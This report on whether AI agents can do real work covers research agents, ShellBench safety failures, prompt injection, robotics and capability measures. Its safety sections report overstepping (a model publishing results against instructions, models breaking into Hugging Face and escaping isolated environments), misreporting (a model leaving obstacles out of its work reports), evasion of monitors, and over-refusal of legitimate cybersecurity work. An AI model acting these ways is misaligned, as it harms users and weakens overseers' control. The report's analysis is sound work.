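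A developer can use another AI model as the judge, which costs much less. But if the judge has a weakness, such as a preference for long answers, the model being trained will learn to exploit it. Greenblatt has a similar concern about self-checking. If a system learns from its own judgments, they must stay accurate even as the system gets better at satisfying them.

### Research that its judges rejected

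Academic research is a good example of work that is hard to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

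The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

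The reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, so a shortage of ideas was not the main cause at first. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and didn't return to them. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem solving, although some co-authors interpret it as faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

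A second trial with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex had similar problems, so neither the first model nor its harness can fully explain them. This agent spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, most of it before testing a promising method on a larger scale.

The study is small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers were also known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and no human team attempted the questions in six days. The results therefore show that the agents did not meet the standard of a top conference, but not how far behind they were compared with people given the same time and money.

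### Mathematics and other checkable research

In mathematics, AI has done much better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check, and that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. At least for mathematics, these results are hard to reconcile with the low capacity for original insight that Heitmann and colleagues reported in September 2025.

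Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and so can a computer if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. An agent can therefore make many attempts at a proof and discard the ones that fail. But when an experiment fails, no program can determine whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too weak, so the agent has to judge that itself.

The two cases also differ in other ways, however. Astra is newer than the models that wrote the rejected papers, and developers may announce the problems their models solve without saying how many the models failed to solve. A proof can also be correct but unimportant, and choosing a problem worth solving takes some of the judgement that the research agents lacked.

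Comparing tasks within one field removes some of these differences. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trial in which agents beat the human record at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task in which success is measured by a single number. The agents failed at open-ended questions in the same field. A stronger test would give the same agent two versions of a research question, one with a fixed measure of success and one without.

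AI reviewers could make open-ended work easier to check. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, partly because the serious objections were mixed in with minor ones. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing the reviewer on a mixture of strong and weak papers would show whether it can tell them apart. If such reviewers can do this reliably, developers could use their verdicts for training.

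## Safety as a condition of deployment

An agent can produce work that passes every review and still be unusable because of what it did along the way. Three safety issues could stop the firm with the invoices from using an agent. The agent might pay a supplier when the clerk only asked it to prepare the payment. A stranger might email the agent a false invoice with instructions to send the money to a new account. Or the developer might block a request from the firm's security staff to look for weaknesses in the payment system, because criminals make such requests too.

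Paying without permission and obeying the stranger are failures of the agent. With the blocked request, the model has the ability, but the customer can't use it.

### Reliable but unsafe

Suppose the agent pays all 400 of the month's invoices in the right amount, but without the clerk's required approval. The firm has lost its main protection against fraud. The Princeton team's overall reliability score would not reflect this, because it leaves out safety.

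OpenAI reports a similar incident, in which an internal model found a significant improvement in a public contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company, but the contest's instructions called for a public post, so the model got around its restrictions and published the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that a model can become very good at achieving a goal and still act against what the person intended.

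### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in everyday tasks. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by subject and wrote 100 tasks based on common subjects, such as choosing a restaurant or booking a clinic appointment. Each task comes with a collection of files, typically about 188, some of them out of date. A few collections include phishing emails.

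The team tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, and ran each task three times in each setting. This came to 53,100 runs, excluding one pairing of model and harness that didn't work. A run passed only if it met every criterion for correctness and safety. In the clinic task, for example, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a time but must not mention the entry in its reply.

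Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all runs and in 9.9% of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion. The table gives results for the four models with the highest pass rates and the model that broke safety requirements most often.

| Model | Runs that passed | Runs that broke a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% |
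| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts at a task 48.8% of the time. The choice of harness made little difference to safety.

These figures allow a rough version of the counterfactual test. Across all models, 44.4% of runs passed. If agents had done the same work without breaking any safety requirements, 49.2% would have passed. If they had met every correctness criterion but broken just as many safety requirements, 84.3% would have passed. Correctness therefore limits agents more than safety does on these tasks, although one leaked password can do more harm than many badly chosen restaurants.

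Some of the safety failures are omissions. The most common one among the tasks chosen for public release was failing to keep a child's school pickup covered, which happened in 79.5% of attempts. An answer that didn't mention the pickup counted as a failure. Other failures are more obviously unsafe. In a task about freight bills, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, agents preparing records for a laptop handover failed to recognise and hide a confidential token in 18.6% of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

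The automated judge also made mistakes. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The judge found that agents met 94% of the safety criteria, so a small error rate among passes can offset a large one among failures. Applying the sample's error rates to all the criteria would raise the failure rate from 6% to about 7%, but a sample of 101 verdicts is too small to make that correction with confidence. Koc and colleagues also count every breach equally, regardless of its severity.

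*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on web, mobile and robotic tasks. The best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while keeping to all the safety constraints, and strong task performance often went together with severe safety violations.

### Manipulation by outsiders

Language models receive both their user's instructions and the material they are working on as text. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, which is called *prompt injection*. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CLAWSAFETY* that a single successful injection against a personal agent with wide access to its user's computer can leak passwords, redirect payments or destroy files.

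An average success rate is a poor guide to this risk because attackers can keep trying. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers will also aim for the largest payment, whereas an ordinary mistake might affect a $20 invoice.

A firm can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that reads emails from strangers could be allowed to draft payments but not send them. This makes the agent less useful, because a clerk has to approve each payment. She will save little time if she has to reread the emails to do so. Better resistance to manipulation would let firms give agents more of the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates.

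Limiting an agent's exposure to strangers doesn't prevent every leak. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), at the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, built 12 realistic tasks to study how agents expose sensitive information when nobody is attacking them.

### Abilities that developers withhold

Security staff and criminals both want to find flaws in software, and models often can't distinguish their requests. Developers respond by making models refuse more requests. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra might also refuse legitimate requests. Such refusals lowered Astra's score on GDPx.

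*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI responded by vetting users instead of relying on the model to screen their requests. Its Daybreak programme gives approved defenders versions that refuse less.

OpenAI introduced Astra in September but opened its most advanced cybersecurity features only to a group of testers, with plans to extend access to more defenders through Daybreak. It has since tightened the limits. The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's plan to reduce refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only for a smaller group that it approves separately. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its two GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity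 work. A customer who switches to the more capable model may therefore get less cybersecurity work done.

### A release and a training run that safety stopped

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and never released it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what work it had done. Customers waited nearly two months for its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November.

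Also in September, an unreleased model gained limited internet access during training, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models now train without internet access, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will not restore access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

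The pause didn't withdraw any existing product, but safety work of this kind can delay the next one. After an earlier incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said that meeting stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Safeguards can also interrupt work after release. OpenAI monitors what Astra does for customers and can pause or end a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes stop legitimate work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

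### How safe is safe enough

Driverless cars are the best-documented example of how people set an acceptable level of safety. The obvious standard is the crash rate of human drivers, but showing that a car meets it takes a great deal of driving, because serious crashes are rare. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. To show a 20% improvement on the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to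 show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has enough data to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Its figures to September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries. Waymo made the comparison itself, and it had to estimate how many minor crashes people never report. The evidence on deaths is still weak, because human drivers would have had only 1.4 deaths over that distance at the national rate, so even zero deaths could be due to chance.

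#### Why the average driver is not the standard

The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk drivers, whose crashes account for about 30% of American road deaths. A driverless car that matched the average would therefore be more dangerous than a sober driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, requiring driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

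Regulators also respond to single failures. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another driver knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Despite a low crash rate, Waymo had to correct its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly broke the law by passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

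Liability is another reason to require self-driving cars to be safer than the average human driver. Millions of human drivers and their insurers share the cost of crashes. If one company's cars drove a billion miles a year at the human fatality rate, about 11 people would die, and the claims could all fall on that company. A software fault, unlike one person's bad driving, may also affect every car at once. Insurers can accept such a risk if the safety record is good enough. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, than for human drivers.

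A firm choosing an office agent rarely has records like these. It may not know how often its clerks reveal private information or exceed their authority, so it has no human rate to compare with ShellBench's 15.7%. The firm may still have to pay for the agent's mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about refunds. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from business policies.

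Developers' tests have the same statistical problem as the cars. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but zero failures in 100 trials, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which could mean dozens of incidents a day at a large firm.

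### Whether safety improves with capability

If safety is a capability like any other, firms may only need to wait for better models. Much of safety depends on ordinary abilities, such as understanding what the user wants and noticing that an email looks suspicious. The three models with the highest pass rates on ShellBench also broke the fewest safety requirements. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

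However, the link between capability and safety is weak. Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth on ShellBench and broke safety requirements more than twice as often as Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra but did about equally well on most of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, a clerk could read in its report that a bank account is reconciled and not learn that three days of transactions were missing.

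More capable models may also need to be safer than their predecessors. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on its hardest simulated company network, without the safeguards in the public versions. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An agent with Astra's abilities could do far more damage than Sol if it ignored its limits. Firms also give better agents more tasks. If agents overstepped their limits in half as large a share of tasks but did ten times as many tasks, there would be five times as many incidents.

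Both views can be right about different jobs. An agent that can only read invoices and draft payments can do limited harm however capable it is, so the level of safety it needs stays about the same, and better models could reach that level. But an agent that needs access to the bank account, the email system and the internet can do more harm as it becomes more capable, so the level it needs rises too.

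Even the narrow job depends on the restrictions holding. In September, OpenAI reviewed its own defences, and its agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said its agents had found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors. But its overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. If that trend continues, firms will be less able to rely on catching agents that exceed their limits, so they will need more evidence that agents choose to stay within them.

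## Perception, computer use and physical skill

An agent trusted with a firm's accounts still has to operate the accounting software. Some programs accept commands from other software, but many have only a screen designed for people, so the agent has to find the right button and click it. Other jobs involve lifting, sorting, cleaning or repairing things, which requires a robot as well as a model.

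### Operating a screen

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 ordinary office tasks in a simulated software company. In many tasks that used the company's file-sharing program, a welcome window covered the page, and agents running in the OpenHands harness often got stuck because they failed to click the "x" to close it.

OpenHands showed the model each page as text. Agents in another harness, OWL RolePlay, worked from pictures of the page and had less trouble with the window, but they clicked on the wrong things more often. Part of the difficulty therefore came from how the harness showed pages to the model. In a later version of the study, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Models did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier, such as reading scanned documents and filling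 in spreadsheets.

Agents also fail to close a moving pop-up in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer workflows by the research group XLANG Lab. An agent has to book a hotel suite while an advertisement drifts across the screen. It correctly decides to click the close button, but the window has moved by the time the click arrives, because the agent works from still screenshots and has to think between looking and acting. A person would follow the window with their eyes and close it easily.

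Models are now good at finding things on a static screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether they can locate buttons and menus in screenshots of professional software. The best model found 18.9% of them when the test came out in early 2025, and OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

XLANG Lab attributes most failures on its test to other causes, such as forgetting a constraint, missing a message that arrives mid-task or not checking the result. But agents are still weak at visual checking. In one task, they read an engineering drawing and built a plausible-looking bracket with the wrong dimensions.

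Agents can often compensate for poor visual perception by working without the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct commands. This approach is fast, but it can cause errors when a program's interface enforces rules that the underlying file doesn't. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

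### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each has about 27 checkpoints on average, and a task's score, s, is the share of the available credit that the agent earns. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses the test, gives formulas for the two ways of combining the scores from N tasks:

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

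full completion = (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ N

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. It must have earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, from September, is also a partial score, about 18 points higher than Opus 4.8's. Comparing it with the 20.6% full completion rate would wrongly suggest that agents had become more than three times as good in under three months. Astra's full completion rate could be anything from zero to 72.6%.

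The tasks also differ. OpenAI used the August version of the test and only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. This may not matter much, because Anthropic reported 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 on the August version, and OpenAI lists 70.2% for the same model on the offline tasks.

Partial scores from different tests are even harder to compare. Xu and colleagues reserved half the credit for finishing the whole task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.3%. Under XLANG Lab's formula, the same work would have scored about 48%.

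Steel.dev, a company that sells web browsers for AI agents, keeps a list of later results.

| System | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, on the offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
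| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's creators |

Apart from Anthropic's modified run, the highest full completion rate is 32.0%. Sai has a better partial score than Muse Spark but finishes fewer tasks, so a firm that needs finished work could choose the wrong system if it relied on partial scores. The cost per completed task has also fallen. Opus 4.8 cost roughly $350 per completed task (about $72 per attempt). By Simular's own figures, Sai cost about $56 per completed task ($15.70 per attempt).

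Developers still publicise partial-credit scores. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its November model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam. A newer test, OS-Omni, covers phones as well as Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Ellis's *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that agents still do much worse than people on long tasks and when they move between platforms.

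### How much work is physical

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) was written to study remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, but its estimate is useful here too. It used O*NET's surveys to classify every occupation, and ruled out working from home if, for example, handling objects was very important to the job or most workers were outdoors every day. It found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely at home and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages, so on average they paid about 45% more than jobs that required being on site.

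The other 63% of jobs are not all physical work, because Dingel and Neiman also ruled out jobs in which dealing directly with the public was very important. A receptionist, for example, may have to be present without lifting anything. Dingel and Neiman's method also classifies each occupation as wholly remote or wholly on-site, so it misses both the two hours of a shift that a nurse might spend on records and the boxes of files that an accountant might occasionally carry.

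Suppose workers in on-site jobs spend 30% of their time at a computer (an invented figure). Then people could do about 56% of all work from home, measured by time (37% + 0.3 × 63%), or about 62% weighted by wages. Even if AI could do all of this work, few on-site jobs would disappear, because someone would still have to do the rest of the work in those jobs.

The 37% may be too high. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard it as an upper bound, and only slightly more than 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic. In work published by CEPR, a network of economists, they also warn that jobs done at home and jobs done on site depend on each other. For example, a warehouse's planners have nothing to plan if nobody moves the boxes.

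### The parts of physical skill

Unloading a dishwasher takes no training for an adult, but it combines several abilities that a robot may lack.

| Ability | What unloading a dishwasher requires |
|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing where a clear glass ends and what is behind it |
| Grasping and manipulation | Choosing where to hold the glass and turning it upright without hitting the rack |
| Touch | Feeling that the glass is wet and starting to slip |
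| Movement | Reaching a high shelf without falling or bumping into anyone |
| Speed | Finishing before someone needs the plates |
| Recovery from error | Noticing a dropped spoon and picking it up |

Perception here includes object permanence, such as remembering that a bowl is behind a closed cupboard door. Models were rated lowest on object permanence in text-based profiles. Strength in one of these abilities only partly compensates for weakness in another. A robot with a poor sense of touch can use excellent cameras to watch for a slipping glass, but its fingers often block the view.

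### From images to movements

Most general-purpose robots now run on *vision-language-action models*. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. People make most of these recordings by controlling a robot remotely, and the model learns to predict the operator's next movements from the camera footage.

At work, the robot repeats a short cycle:

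1. Its cameras take pictures, and its joints report their positions.
2. The model combines these with an instruction such as "put the plate in the sink".
3. It produces a short sequence of movements for the arms and hands.
4. The robot carries out some of them, then takes new pictures.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, generated movements much as a language model generates words, dividing each direction of motion into 256 steps and choosing one step at a time. In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which refines random movements into a smooth sequence of 50. On its fastest robots, π0 carried out half a second of movement before using new images. If a cup tips over during that time, the robot responds too late, like the agent that clicks where the advertisement used to be.

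General models can now control robots too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress on robotics tests. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company as saying that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. But a model can rank high and still have a low success rate, and simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones.

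### Trials in homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a robot running its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in sinks, tidied clothes and wiped up spills. The company had collected about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes and other places. In the company's tests, training on this variety of places made the robot nearly as good in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is good evidence that robots can cope with unfamiliar rooms, but the company chose the tasks and gave partial credit for incomplete ones.

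The result was lower in an outside test, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. Its organisers, researchers at Stanford, set 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation and supplied 10,000 demonstrations by people controlling the same simulated robot. The winning team built its system on π0.5 and scored 26%, including partial credit. Many tasks were harder than clearing a counter because the robot had to move between rooms and handle several objects. People could complete the tasks using the same robot, so its body did not limit the winning system.

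Physical Intelligence later attempted a list of household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as turning a sock the right way out and using a key. The company reported success in about half of its attempts after collecting a few hours of recordings for each task. A version of its model that had the same recordings but no earlier robot training completed none of the tasks.

### Factories and warehouses

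Factories already use more than 4 million industrial robots, which are fast and accurate when every part arrives in the same position. Newer trials test whether robots can handle more variety.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested them for 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. It reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. The robots had to load three parts every 84 seconds, which would be about 129 an hour without interruptions. Stops on the production line could account for the difference. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift, but these targets don't show how often people had to help.

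In the same month, Agility Robotics announced that its humanoid robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Digit had worked there for about 17 months, so it averaged fewer than 300 containers per working day. Amazon's engineers reported more than 500,000 attempts by a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric shelves, using sensors to measure how hard it presses. They said it packed about as quickly and densely as people. This is the strongest of the three results because it compares the robot with people, although Amazon measured its own robot at a single task.

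Physical Intelligence said in November 2025 that a newer model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. In April 2026 the start-up Generalist AI reported an average success rate of 99% on a few repetitive tasks, such as folding boxes, for which it had trained its model separately. These results show what robots can do when they have been prepared for a particular job. That may be enough for a factory but not for a household.

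In 2026, another start-up, Positronic Robotics, compared four models from other developers at moving items from one bin to another, a common warehouse job. The person supervising each run didn't know which model was in control. The best model moved about 64 items an hour. A person controlling the same robot arm remotely moved about 330, and a person using their own hands moved more than 1,300.

By these figures, a model as good as the remote operator would make the robot about five times as fast, but still only a quarter as fast as a person working by hand. The rest of the gap comes from the arm, the gripper and what an operator can sense through them. A model might eventually use the arm better than a remote operator can, so the operator's 330 items an hour isn't a strict maximum.

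### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This observation, now called *Moravec's paradox*, is consistent with models solving research-level mathematics while robots struggle with kitchen tasks. It also supports Frey and Osborne's choice of perception and manipulation as a barrier to automation.

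Despite the paradox, tasks on OSWorld 2.0 that were harder for people were mostly harder for AI agents too. Agents did badly on 76.3% of tasks that take people over two hours and on 44.4% of those that take under 30 minutes. But only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for agents, partly because some required actions such as closing a moving window.

Moravec used evolution to explain why perception and movement are hard for machines, and Erdil gives the same reason for expecting physical skill to come after scientific reasoning. Evolution has refined animals' sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult these skills are. The explanation doesn't predict when robots will catch up, and it fits vision poorly. Recognising objects is also an ancient skill, yet AI became good at labelling photographs years before it could prove difficult theorems.

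A shortage of data explains that exception better, because the web contains billions of photographs but few records of how hands move and what they feel. The roboticist Ken Goldberg noted in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years, or nearly 900 million hours, to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation in November 2025 and was adding 10,000 a week. If that rate doubled every year, the company would reach 900 million hours in about 11 years. If robots needed only a hundredth as much data, it would take about four. These are only illustrations, because an hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but they show how much the timing depends on whether general training reduces the need for robot data. Fable 5.2's result on RoboDojo suggests that it can.

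The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts more weight on hardware, especially touch. He describes an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after an anaesthetic had numbed their fingertips. Human hands have roughly 17,000 touch sensors, and video of people working doesn't record what they detect. If Brooks is right, better models will soon let robots handle boxes and folded shirts, but work such as threading cables or nursing will require better robot hands. Progress would then depend on manufacturing, which usually moves more slowly than software.

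Cost could delay adoption even after robots have the necessary skill. A hypothetical robot that costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $20,000 of maintenance a year would cost $10 an hour if it worked 4,000 hours a year. To compete with a worker who costs $25 an hour, it would have to work at least 40% as fast, and faster still if someone had to supervise it. The same robot would cost about $110 an hour if it spent only an hour a day unloading dishwashers and tidying one home. Robots should therefore spread first to jobs that repeat the same movements all day, which is where most of the pilots are.

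## Whether a single intelligence measure predicts usefulness

Fable 5.2's reported success with simulated robots suggests that AI systems may have a general ability that improves their work on almost everything. If so, a firm could choose a system by one overall score instead of testing its reading, planning and reliability separately.

An overall score might predict which of two systems will do a task better, whether a system will do it well enough to use, or how much money the system will save. Each of these predictions needs its own evidence.

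### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| E | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlation is 0.8 between reading and mathematics, 0.8 between reading and coding, and 0.7 between mathematics and coding. Factor analysis looks for a smaller number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce these correlations. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their *loadings*, which are their own correlations with the factor:

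correlation of tests 1 and 2 = loading of test 1 × loading of test 2

The *general factor* is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores. In this example, the loadings on this factor must be 0.956 for reading and 0.837 for both mathematics and coding. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 91% for reading and 70% for each of the other two tests, or 77% on average.

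The calculation doesn't show why the models differ. Model E might be larger or newer than model A, or it might have been trained on similar questions. The factor also doesn't measure how good the models are in absolute terms. If every mathematics score were 20 points lower, the correlations and loadings would be the same, although model B would get every mathematics question wrong.

### Intelligence and job performance in people

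Charles Spearman described a general factor in people's test results in 1904, and psychologists have since studied whether it predicts success at work. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and estimated a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31.

They disagreed mainly about a statistical correction. Researchers can measure job performance only for people who were hired. If an employer hires only high scorers, low scorers are missing from the data and the test looks less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual adjustment was too large because many of the studies had tested existing employees who had not been hired on the basis of their scores.

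If ability and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.51 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers performs better about 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.31, the figure is about 60%. So even for people, a general test leaves most of the differences in performance unexplained.

Neither estimate can be applied to AI. Both describe how performance varies among people who already have the basic abilities their jobs require, and an AI system may lack some of those abilities. Prunty and colleagues also warn that a model's training data may include published psychological tests or close copies of them. A high score could then result from training on the questions rather than from an ability that carries over to work.

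### One factor or several in AI

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people.

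Some of this difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes its scores less subject to chance. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the 0.45–0.50 usual in people. The tests also covered a narrower range than a human intelligence test and included nothing on spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac avoid calling the factor intelligence.

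Another study found a less unified picture. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and extracted three factors:

- **Comprehension**, such as answering questions about a passage, accounted for 33% of the variance.
- **Language modelling**, or predicting the next word of a text, accounted for 31%.
- **Reasoning**, such as solving mathematical problems, accounted for 17%.

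The factors were related, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, but they didn't always improve together. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), a trade-off that a single score would not show.

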